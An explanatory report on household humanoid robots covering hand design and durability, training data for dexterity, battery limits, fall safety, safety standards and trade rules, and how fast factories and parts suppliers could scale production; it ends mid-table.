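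Most joints also need a reducer, a gearbox that lowers a motor's speed and raises its turning force. 1X says robot hands commonly use ratios of 100:1 or 200:1, and the friction in such gears keeps the motor from detecting a light touch. NEO's tendon drive uses about 5:1 to 15:1. A motor's inertia adds resistance at the finger that grows with the square of the ratio, so the same motor adds a hundredth as much resistance at 10:1 as at 100:1. If a drawer closes on NEO's finger, the finger gives way and the motor measures the push. But a lower ratio requires a stronger motor, because the gears multiply its force less.

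Sensors in the skin of NEO's hands measure pressure, the point of contact and sideways pull. Sideways pull is the most useful of these in a kitchen, because it can show that a wet glass is starting to slip while the robot can still tighten its grip.

### Water and wear

1X rates NEO's hands IP68, which means they can go underwater. The repair site iFixit lists the rest of the body as IP44, or splash-proof. NEO could therefore wash a pan in the sink but probably shouldn't help anyone shower.

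Wear is harder to judge. The specifications on iFixit list a tendon drive life of 2 million cycles at normal load and 100,000 at three times that load, with a one-day service to replace the drive. If a finger bends ten times a minute for four hours a day, it goes through 2,400 cycles a day, and the drive would last about 830 days, or a little over two years. Just 120 bends a day at triple load would be enough to wear it out in the same time. On these assumptions, an owner would need at least one replacement during NEO's three-year warranty.

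At 2,400 cycles a day, a hand that failed after a month of housework, as Musk fears for Optimus, would have completed about 72,000 cycles. Honda reports that its multi-fingered hand has completed more than 450,000, equal to about six months of housework, including 24,000 while lifting a 5 kg weight. The hand may last much longer, because Honda's figure is the number completed so far.

1X also says that in its own tests, NEO's wrist joints have passed 2 million cycles under high loads and whole fingers have been through millions. A test rig bends a clean finger the same way each time, while a hand used in a kitchen also has to withstand grit, detergent and drawers that jam.

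### How hands delayed Optimus

Tesla planned to build at least 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 but dropped the goal, partly because of the hands, according to heise online's *Optimus Bot*. TeslaMagz says that the target fell to about 2,000 and that bodies without finished hands piled up. Electrek reported that Tesla told suppliers the hands couldn't carry enough weight and that transmission parts wore out quickly, and that Tesla expected the redesign to cause a delay of at least two months. DIGITIMES reported in July 2025 that Tesla was testing sample hands from at least three outside suppliers.

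More than a year later, Tesla still hadn't solved the problem. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported in September 2026 that output had risen roughly tenfold in recent months, but that Tesla was having trouble with the hands on its production lines. In October a Tesla engineer told analysts that the hand was one of the hardest pieces of hardware and that the reliability of custom gears was still a concern. Lambert reports Musk's explanation that fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and that robots can't heal the way skin does. According to 易, most of the robot's other electromechanical design has begun to stabilize.

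1X seems to be further along. By July 2026 it had made hundreds of its new hands and could make 10,000 during the year. Each robot needs two, so that would equip 5,000 NEOs, half the number that customers booked in the first five days.

### Brooks's argument about touch

A durable hand is of little use if the robot can't learn to use it. In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that makers are training their robots on the wrong data.

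Brooks first describes how much people depend on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light contact, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a demonstration at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled several matches and took four times as long, although she could still see and feel the forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand.

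Most training data for humanoids doesn't record touch. Figure and Tesla both said they would train robots on video of people doing tasks, which shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Teleoperation is only a little better. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says operators can't feel forces at the robot's wrists, can do little with the fingers except open and close them, and are accurate only to about one to three centimeters. Holson thinks this is good enough for folding towels, because the operator can see whether the grip is right.

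The makers hope that enough data will solve the problem, as it did for speech, images and language. Brooks replies that in those cases the learning started from signals that engineers had prepared with human senses in mind. Speech software cuts sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and separates the frequencies, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep what a listener needs. Image software had built-in structure, modeled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, that let it recognize a cat anywhere in a picture. Language models start from writing, which people invented to record speech. But nobody has developed a way to record touch, store it and play it back.

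Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. Their training usually links current sensor readings to the next movement, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

The historical part of this argument is weaker than the part about data. Newer image models, called vision transformers, work very well without much of the built-in structure that Brooks describes. But their developers had billions of photographs to train them on, and touch has no equivalent of the photograph.

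### How far robots can get without touch

Robots have done more by sight since Brooks wrote than his essay suggested they would. Physical Intelligence's arms fold laundry with two-jaw grippers, and GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot with robots that had no sense of touch. A fair amount of housework evidently needs neither fingers nor touch. But people insert plugs partly by feel, and GPT-6 Astra never managed to insert one with a real robot.

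These successes don't refute Brooks, who disputes the claim that humanoids will take over any manual job a person can do. A robot that can load a dishwasher but can't button a shirt wouldn't meet that standard, but most households would still welcome it.

In a further objection, one reader of the essay mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody who lacks touch can pick the right object out of a bag without looking. Another reader suggested that robots could make up for missing touch with other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks did not dispute this, since he objects only to relying on ordinary cameras. A third asked whether robots need to be as fast as people, given that they can work all day. Brooks replied that robots trained this way wouldn't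 learn the tasks at all, so speed wasn't the issue.

A reader playing devil's advocate made the best case for learning from video. Language models became fluent without ever seeing or feeling the things that words refer to, which skeptics had said was impossible, so perhaps enough video could make a robot dexterous. But the reader conceded that there is no internet-scale data for dexterity.

Makers are adding the missing sensors. Honda's hand has force sensors in the fingertips and 288 channels of touch sensing, far fewer than the 17,000 receptors in a human hand, though catching a slipping glass may not need nearly that many. The harder problem is getting skilled demonstrations that include touch. If an operator in a headset can't feel what the robot's fingers touch, the recording contains touch readings but doesn't show how a person would have responded to them. Brooks describes one attempt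 to fix this, by Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 cm from their own, moves both hands together, and feels the forces at the robot's joints.

1X is instead relying on the number of robots it can put in homes. Every grasp by a NEO records force and contact, so thousands of them could build up the touch data that nobody has yet. The company says that with its new hands, data is the only remaining limit on what robots can do. This concedes much of Brooks's argument, because 1X has the sensors but still has to collect the recordings. Its videos of NEO zipping a jacket and plugging in a USB-C cable don't settle the matter, because Brooks's complaint is that such hands do one task well on video but generalize poorly to others.

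Brooks is probably right that video alone won't teach robots to do up buttons or find keys in a bag. But that is a weaker argument against a useful home robot, since so much of housework is picking things up, carrying them and putting them away.

### What the battery allows

NEO's battery holds 842 watt-hours and lasts about four hours, so the robot uses about 210 watts on average. Harder work drains the battery sooner. If carrying laundry upstairs doubled the power draw, a full charge would last about two hours.

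NEO's quick charging has to supply 2,100 watts, not counting losses, to add an hour of running time in six minutes. An ordinary 15-amp outlet in the United States supplies at most 1,800 watts, and only about 1,440 for long periods, so the fastest rate would need a stronger circuit or a charger with its own battery. At 1,440 watts, adding an hour of running time would take about nine minutes.

| Work in a day | Energy used | Charging during the day, quick rate | Charging during the day, ordinary US outlet |
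|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 842 Wh | None | None |
| 8 hours | 1,684 Wh | 24 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 12 hours | 2,526 Wh | 48 minutes | 70 minutes |

The table assumes that the robot starts the day fully charged and charges at a constant rate, although charging usually slows as the battery fills. Even if the real times were twice as long, charging would hardly limit a household robot, because few families have eight hours of chores a day and the robot can charge while they sleep or eat.

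The timing of charging breaks matters more than their length. A robot carrying a pot of soup needs enough charge left to put the pot down and walk to the charger. Keeping 10% in reserve would shorten the working time on a four-hour charge by about 24 minutes.

Slow AI also drains the battery, because a legged robot uses power just to stand. If each task took about an hour, as one once did for GPT-6 Astra on the G1, NEO might finish only three or four tasks per charge.

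Lithium-ion batteries also commonly lose about a fifth of their capacity within 500 to 1,000 full charges. At eight hours of work a day, NEO would use two full charges daily, and its runtime could fall from four hours per charge to a little over three within 8 to 16 months. At two hours a day, the same loss would take about three to five years.

### Why a balancing robot is dangerous

In an emergency, a factory robot bolted to the floor can cut its power and let the brakes hold its arm. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. If the battery fails or someone presses an emergency stop, it falls and may hit anyone or anything nearby.

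A falling robot releases roughly *E = mgh* of energy, where *m* is its mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and *h* is the height of its center of mass. NEO weighs about 30 kg. If its center of mass is 0.88 m up, a little over half its height, a fall releases about 260 joules. A 70 kg robot with its center of mass at 1 m releases about 690 joules. A 5 kg bowling ball would have to drop from about 5 m to land with as much energy as NEO, and from about 14 m to match the heavier robot.

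A person underneath wouldn't absorb all of this, because the floor and the robot's joints would take some of it, but a toddler might still take a large share. If a stiff robot of NEO's height toppled like a tree, its head would hit the floor at about 7 meters per second regardless of its weight.

The motors can make a fall more dangerous. Brooks says today's humanoids balance by using powerful motors to push back quickly against any wobble. If the push works, the legs release the extra energy into the ground over the next few steps. If the robot falls anyway, the legs can accelerate through the air and hit someone hard.

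Small humanoids can give a false impression of how safe large ones would be. A robot twice as big in every direction has eight times the mass, and Brooks estimates that it needs eight times the energy to balance. Its fall releases 16 times the energy, because its center of mass also starts twice as high.

Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 meters from a full-sized walking robot, a distance that hardly any kitchen is big enough to allow. He was too close to an Agility Robotics Digit when it fell a few years ago, and he hasn't gone near a walking one since.

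### Lighter bodies, soft covers and wheels

1X makes NEO safer mainly by keeping it light, which gives it less than 40% of the fall energy of the 70 kg robot in the example. But iFixit lists a top running speed of 6.2 meters per second, at which a 30 kg robot would carry about 580 joules, more than twice the energy of its fall. At its walking speed of 1.4 meters per second, it would carry about 29 joules. Limiting a home robot to a walk is therefore one of the easiest safety measures available, since it takes only software.

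Soft covers reduce the force of an impact by absorbing it over a longer distance. If all 260 joules were absorbed within 1 cm, the average force would be 26,000 newtons. Over 4 cm, it would be 6,500 newtons. That is still dangerous on a small area, so padding helps much more when an arm bumps someone than when the whole robot falls on them. According to the specifications, NEO's joints also have no gaps that could pinch a finger.

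The same list gives NEO a Head Injury Criterion of less than 250. Engineers calculate this number from how sharply a head accelerates in an impact, and US crash tests allow up to 700 for an adult dummy. A score below 250 is much less reassuring if it describes a blow from a moving arm rather than the worst likely accident, because a falling robot hits with far more mass than an arm does.

Other makers are trying to build robots that sense people before or during contact. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, whose company is developing a humanoid with touch sensing over its whole body, distinguishes a machine that is clever on average from one that is safe in the worst case. This matters for robots that run on language models, because a model that correctly judges where a baby is 99.9% of the time would do very well on an AI benchmark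 but would still make alarming mistakes in a nursery.

Wheels remove most of the danger of falling if the base is wide and heavy enough to stand without power. Brooks calls wheeled robots inherently safer, but a robot that balances on two wheels still falls over when it loses power. A stable wheeled robot is probably the better choice for a buyer with small children and no stairs.

### Which safety rules apply, and when

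Safety standards have fallen behind the robots. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered standards or cybersecurity. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a set of slides by Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM, lists balance, emotional influence and untrained users among the risks that existing standards overlook, and all three apply to home robots.

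The most relevant standard is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, according to *Robotics*, a page from the German standards body DIN. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes a new edition that will cover service robots in personal and commercial use, including the conditions under which they may touch people. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025. The new edition was still unpublished in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes*. Until it appears, makers can use the 2014 edition, which predates the current generation of humanoids.

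Another standard, ISO 25785-1, deals with robots that must balance, but it won't cover homes. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits it to workplaces that keep the public out and refers readers to ISO 13482 for household robots. The standard was at the committee-draft stage in June 2026. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to completion in mid-2028. Household standards may later include ISO 25785-1's methods for testing falls.

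Humanoids generally count as machinery in the European Union, so a maker has to assess their safety and attach a CE mark before selling them, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz. A new Machinery Regulation replaces the current directive on January 20, 2027, and the recent delays to the EU's AI Act don't postpone it. The new regulation adds requirements on cybersecurity and autonomous mobile machines, according to slides from France's workplace-safety institute, INRS (2025). Some machines whose safety depends on machine learning will also need a check by an independent body. 1X plans to expand beyond the United States from 2027, so any NEO sold in Europe will probably fall under the new rules.

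China released a national system of standards for humanoids and embodied AI on February 28, 2026. RobotToday's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* calls it the first of its kind in the world. Such a system mainly sets out which standards the industry needs and how they fit together, so it seems closer to a plan than a license to sell. Companion robots may face separate rules. In July, regulators and industry experts called for clear ethical boundaries for robots that offer emotional companionship, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026).

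The measure most able to stop a sale is a US national security restriction. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put advanced robots made abroad on its list of unacceptable risks. Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026) explains that new models on the list can't get the authorization that importers and sellers generally need. This affects Chinese humanoids most. NEO, which 1X builds in California, should be less affected.

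| Rule | Status | Covers humanoids at home? | Could it stop a sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition in use, new edition awaiting publication | Yes | Not by itself, because it is voluntary |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026, due around mid-2028 | No, only closed workplaces | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 20, 2027 | Yes | Yes, in the EU |
| China's standard system | Released in February 2026 | Yes, in principle | Probably not by itself |
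| FCC list | In effect since July 2026 | Yes, if made abroad | Yes, for new models in the United States |

### Delay, or limits on what robots may do

Brooks predicts that nobody will certify walking humanoids to share space with people until someone builds a much safer kind. This could delay deployment in factories, where employers need to show that the workplace is safe. A reader who appeared to work for Agility told Brooks in 2025 that a 24-month plan for a robot that could leave its enclosure was conservative. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that humanoids should start working without fences within 18 months, or by about April 2028, although the standards aren't ready.

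Homes are more dangerous places for a humanoid than factories, but American households can buy one without a safety certificate. The lack of a finished standard is therefore unlikely to delay first sales in the United States. In Europe it could delay a maker by some months, because without a suitable standard the company has to make its own case that the robot is safe. Even there, a mark of conformity is weaker evidence of safety than buyers might assume. INRS's *Machines mobiles autonomes* (2026) warns that makers are already selling autonomous machines they declared compliant before the technology is fully mature.

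Gathering evidence from real homes will take longer than completing the paperwork. Erikk Cass of iMerit, which prepares training data for AI, told Koetsier that children, pets, clutter and changing light make homes especially hard for robots. Cass thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in their systems for learning from rare failures. iMerit sells such services, so Cass has a reason to stress the gap, but self-driving car companies did need years of driving before they could remove the safety drivers.

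Rules and liability are more likely to limit what the first robots may do. A cautious maker might keep its robot at walking speed, bar it from rooms with sleeping babies, and forbid it to carry boiling water or to climb stairs while someone is below. A household could accept these limits, but a ban on lifting or supporting people would matter more. It would prevent the robot from helping frail owners out of bed, the job many families would pay the most for.

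## How fast humanoid robots can be manufactured

Even a humanoid that did chores safely would reach few homes until factories could make it in large numbers. Estimates of humanoid shipments in 2025 range from about 13,000 to 18,000. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). For comparison, 1% of American households is about 1.3 million homes.

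### How many humanoids makers ship

Research firms' estimates of shipments differ widely. For 2025, the lowest is Omdia's, reported in TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). The next lowest is in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Tarre (2026) reports IDC's, the highest, in *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three different counts, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives IDC's.

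| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | About 13,000 | — |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | — | 19,100 |
| Chinese industry alliance | — | More than 30,000, from Chinese makers alone |

Different definitions explain some of the gap. IDC includes machines of "semi-human form", such as a torso with a head and two arms on a wheeled base. Its total for early 2026 is higher than Counterpoint's, even though it counts only about 5,000 Unitree robots and Counterpoint counts more than 7,000. IDC must therefore be counting about 11,000 machines from smaller makers, compared with Counterpoint's 5,000 or so.

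Counterpoint's figure for 2025 also covers installations, which can include robots that a company builds and uses itself. Counterpoint ranked Tesla fifth that year, while IDC listed Tesla's robot as still in internal testing. The Chinese alliance's count is the hardest to reconcile with the others, and the alliance, as an industry group, has a reason to report a high number.

These disagreements have a fairly small effect on forecasts because shipments are growing quickly. Counterpoint's figures imply about 11,000 shipments a quarter in the first half of 2026 and more than 16,000 in the third quarter, so shipments were doubling about every eight months. At that rate, a count of half the true number would put a forecast off by about eight months.

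If makers ship as many robots in the fourth quarter as in the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000. That would be slightly more than the 50,000 that Counterpoint projected in August, but far less than the 90,000 that Bank of America projected.

Market researchers have mostly underestimated humanoid shipments. In July 2024, Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* predicted 38,000 shipments a year by 2030, and makers shipped more than that in nine months of 2026. In April 2026, IDC predicted more than 510,000 shipments in 2030, and by October it had raised the figure to 750,000.

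### Who buys them, and why most are Chinese

Hardly any of these robots go to homes. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts more than 60% of shipments in entertainment, research and the production of training data. About 19% went to jobs greeting, guiding or serving people, 13% to factories and 5% to warehouses. That leaves at most about 3%, or fewer than 700 robots in six months, for all other uses, including homes. A few more may have gone to hobbyists whom Counterpoint counts as researchers.

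IDC similarly found that laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centers took about 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% a year earlier. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) seems to contradict this by putting more than 70% in "industrial and commercial applications", but that category most likely includes robots that companies rent out for performances, a large business in China.

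A robot that dances at a shopping mall doesn't need to load a dishwasher, so these sales are weak evidence of demand for household help. But they pay for production lines and suppliers that could later be used to make household robots. UBTECH, the fourth-largest maker in Counterpoint's count, has already started a brand called UWORLD for companionship, education and entertainment at home.

Chinese companies made about 95% of the humanoids shipped in 2025 and in early 2026, according to IDC, and customers in China bought about 78% of those shipped in early 2026. IDC attributes the Chinese companies' lead to a complete domestic supply chain, faster product changes and lower costs. A maker can change a joint and test the new version sooner if its motor and gearbox suppliers are in the same industrial cluster than if it has to wait for parts from overseas.

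Western companies have also sold very few robots. In 2025, Apptronik, Figure and Agility were mostly running pilots and shipped tens of units, according to Tarre. China's share could therefore fall quite fast if even one American factory reached the volumes its owner has promised.

### Why the six-month doubling time is a weak guide

The most careful study of robot production, which Denain and Rivière published for Epoch AI in April 2026, compares humanoids with four kinds of robot that companies already make in larger numbers.

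| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuums | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, makers would build about 75 million in 2031, more than twice the number of wheeled robots they made in 2025. Denain and Rivière call this extrapolation highly speculative, for two reasons. Makers can go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand with a workshop and some investors, but they need new factories and suppliers to go from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers want a humanoid for research or publicity, and the limited number of laboratories and trade shows limits that demand.

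Past growth in humanoid production is still some evidence of future growth, because companies have plenty of room to produce faster and more cheaply. They haven't yet invested much in automated production lines, because they haven't needed them. Growth in four-legged robot production is a more reliable guide, since many customers buy those robots for inspection and security work. Growth can later slow even for a successful type of robot. Makers were selling close to 100,000 robotic arms a year in the 1990s, but growth then leveled off until Chinese manufacturing revived it in the 2010s.

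Growth in humanoid robot shipments may already be slowing a little. Doubling every six months would have taken shipments from 16,000 in 2025 to 64,000 in 2026, about 10,000 more than makers now seem likely to ship.

### What a surge in demand could do

Denain and Rivière mainly asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Almost every employer would then want them, and money would hardly limit production. Denain and Rivière estimated how quickly manufacturers could respond by looking at cases in which a war created sudden demand for complicated goods.

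In the table, a multiplier of 2 means production doubled in a year. The last column shows the multiplier after the shock divided by the one before it.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
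| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

In the most comparable cases, the speed-up was a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Denain and Rivière apply this range to a scenario in which the surge comes at the end of 2027. They assume that by then the doubling time for humanoids will have lengthened to nine months and makers will be producing about 200,000 a year.

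A nine-month doubling time means production grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, production would grow about 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year. After three years, it would be roughly 44 to 170 times as high, or about 9 to 34 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière round this to 10 to 30 million by the end of 2030.

The starting point looks realistic so far. The 16,000 robots of the third quarter of 2026 are equivalent to 64,000 a year. If that rate doubles every eight or nine months, it will reach about 230,000 to 270,000 a year by the end of 2027.

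Wartime production may be a poor guide to how fast robot production could grow, but it isn't clear whether robot production would grow faster or slower. A machine that could replace much of the world's manual labor would be worth far more than tanks or shells were, so companies would have a stronger motive to remove obstacles. But governments are unlikely to order car factories to make household robots. Even with government money and wartime urgency, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

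### How long it takes to build the factories

The wartime multipliers show how fast production has grown in the past but not what would limit humanoid production, so Denain and Rivière made a separate estimate from the factories and parts that humanoids need.

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. With unlimited money, a Chinese humanoid factory could probably open in six to nine months, although 10 to 12 months is more typical. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more. A company in a hurry can convert an existing plant instead. Ford took eight to ten months to switch a plant in Louisville from gasoline to electric vehicles.

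Denain and Rivière estimate how much factory space humanoids would need from Agility's RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory in the United States with a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will make 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 vehicles per square foot of a car plant. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, which they equate to about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take around 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

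Those numbers are large but manageable for the world's car and electronics industries. The density is more doubtful, because RoboFab currently makes only about 150 to 500 humanoids a year and would need to make at least 12 times as many to reach even the reduced target.

The time needed to build manufacturing capacity matters most just after demand surges. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, makers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving only about two years of full-speed growth before the end of 2030.

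### Reducers, roller screws and fingers

A humanoid also needs parts that other industries don't buy in huge numbers. The scarcest are reducers, the precision gearboxes in the joints. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are all plentiful. Factories make about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them.

Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each part by the number that one robot needs. Their model humanoid has six planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one and share the load. These suit weight-bearing joints, such as those in the thighs. Suppliers make about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 robots. The robot also has four cycloidal reducers, in which a disc rolls around inside a ring of pins. These are common in elbows, and suppliers make 2 million a year, also enough for 500,000 robots.

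Strain wave reducers use a thin, flexible gear that bends as it turns, so they fit into tight spaces such as wrists. Production of about 12 million reducers a year would be enough for a million humanoids.

Some humanoids also use planetary roller screws, which convert a motor's rotation into motion in a straight line. As the central screw turns, the threaded rollers around it move a rod in or out, which can bend a knee. Because many threads share the load, the screw can withstand the repeated shocks of walking.

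| Part | Humanoids a year that current output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

These ceilings assume that humanoid makers could buy the world's entire output. That assumption makes them too high, because makers of factory robots will keep buying reducers too. For some parts, though, the ceilings may be too low, because suppliers publish little about how much they make.

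The supply of reducers is unlikely to stop the present growth in humanoid production soon. If production kept growing at its late-2026 pace, it would reach 500,000 a year in the second half of 2028. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to have at least doubled by 2028 and quadrupled by 2030, even without a surge. Reducer teeth need to be accurate to within micrometers, which is demanding but doesn't require the clean rooms and nanometer precision of a chip factory. Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily and accepting lower profits than the Japanese companies that used to dominate.

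Dexterous hands could make the shortage much worse. The model humanoid has about 22 reducers and simple hands. Tesla's newest hand has about 22 degrees of freedom, so if each of these needed its own small gearbox, a pair of hands would add 44 and triple the total. If all 44 were strain wave reducers, the world's current output of those would supply only about 214,000 robots instead of a million. (Denain and Rivière give 50 actuators for each Optimus hand, but this is more than twice the degrees of freedom and may be the number for both hands together.)

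Finger gearboxes are also far smaller than those in a hip or knee, so a supplier can't necessarily make them on its existing machines. NEO's tendon-driven hands avoid some of this problem because they need only low gear ratios, which simpler gears can probably provide. A maker could also sell a robot with two-jaw grippers, which fold laundry quite well. A company that wants to reach millions of homes quickly might have to accept less capable hands.

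Denain and Rivière lower their estimates after accounting for limits on factories and parts. If demand surges at the end of 2027, they consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030. They call 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer suppliers expand aggressively and new factories open on schedule. Making more than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably very simple designs.

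Those figures assume that people run the expansion and that robots don't help build more robots. Even so, the lower range starts above the 1.2 million humanoids that Bank of America expects in 2030 and is two to four times IDC's forecast of 750,000. This is presumably because neither forecast assumes a sudden jump in what robots can do.

### Magnets and the machines that make gears

The motors in a humanoid's joints generally use magnets made with rare earths, a group of metals whose supply China dominates. These magnets are strong for their weight, which matters because a robot's arm has to lift itself as well as its load. IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) reports that even American makers that produce many of their own parts depend on China for motors, actuators, batteries and rare earths.

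In April 2025, China began requiring export licenses for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Musk told investors that month that the rule was affecting Optimus. The rule lets the Chinese government slow production at foreign factories without cutting off their supply, and a maker can't ship a robot that is missing even a few motors. Motors made without rare earths are usually heavier for the same force.

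American suppliers that want to replace Chinese gearboxes also need machines to make them. In *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, Sun (2026) found that the United States imports about half of its machine tools, worth $5.8 billion in 2025. Sun could not confirm that any American company builds machines for grinding small gears in volume. If none does, an American supplier would have to import these machines or wait for an American company to develop them before it could make millions of finger gearboxes.

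### US restrictions on foreign robots

The FCC's restriction on robots made abroad took effect on July 28, 2026. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops may keep importing and selling models that the agency had already approved. New models need a Conditional Approval from the Department of War. *Covered List Roundup*, from the law firm Wiley, says that applicants must commit to moving production to the United States. In October, the FCC granted the first waiver allowing a company to change the hardware of an approved robot.

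The rule applies to any robot made abroad, so an American company with a factory in Mexico would face the same obstacle as Unitree. Most of the harm to Chinese makers will come later, as the models they already sell in America become outdated.

IDC modeled a worst case in which the restriction lasts until 2030. In that case, humanoid sales in the United States would be 41% below IDC's normal forecast in 2027 and 58% below it in 2030. American manufacturers couldn't make up the shortfall at first, because IDC doesn't expect them to reach mass production until the end of 2028. Chinese companies would send more robots to Europe, so the restriction could delay humanoids in American homes without slowing world production much.

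It is less certain whether the United States will impose new tariffs on robots. On October 28, President Trump issued a proclamation calling imports of robots and industrial machinery a threat to national security. It sets no new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open* (2026). Officials have until April 26, 2027, 180 days in all, to negotiate with trading partners, and tariffs could follow. In a separate case, AFP's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026) reported on November 25 that the United States had proposed duties over alleged excess manufacturing capacity. A tariff on parts would also hurt American robot makers, because they buy many of their parts from China.

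According to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), Congress is also considering a defense bill that would stop the Pentagon, but not private buyers, from buying humanoids from foreign adversaries. The House of Representatives passed the bill in July.

### What 1X and Tesla have produced

1X planned to make 10,000 NEOs in its first year of production, but it does not appear to have published how many it has finished. By July it had made hundreds of new hands, enough for a few hundred robots at most.

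Outside counts also suggest that 1X and Tesla shipped few robots. Leju ranked fifth in Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026 with 650 robots shipped, so 1X and Tesla must each have shipped fewer. In the count that TechNode reported, all companies outside China together shipped fewer than 600. Both counts may exclude robots that a maker kept for its own staff, as 1X was doing at the time.

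Tesla, which dropped its goal of building 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025, has not disclosed its output either. The tenfold rise in the months before September 2026 may have started from a very low level.

In January 2026, Musk said that Tesla would convert the Model S and Model X production area at its factory in Fremont, California, to make Optimus robots, aiming eventually for a million a year. Converting an existing plant avoids much of the two-year wait for a new one. But a million humanoids with ordinary reducers would need twice as many planetary and cycloidal gearboxes as the world now makes, so Tesla's suppliers would have to expand too. Musk's target for production at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027, is about a year earlier than IDC's date for American makers in general.

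### How long until 1% of US households have one?

A yearly production figure is easier to interpret as a number of homes supplied. If 20% of the world's humanoids went to homes, and a quarter of those went to homes in the United States, American households would receive 5% of world output.

Both shares are guesses. The home share is far above today's 3% or less and may be too high for the years just after a surge. A warehouse could use a capable robot for two or three shifts a day, while a family might need it for two hours, so employers could outbid most households until production caught up.

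If American homes receive *r* robots in the first year and deliveries double every *d* years, the total after *T* years is about *r* × *d* / ln 2 × (2^(*T*/*d*) − 1). The table shows when the total reaches 1.3 million, counting from the end of 2030, if production stays constant and if it doubles every two years. It assumes one robot per household.

| World production at the end of 2030 | Robots a year for US homes | 1% of households, level production | 1% of households, doubling every two years |
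|---|---|---|---|
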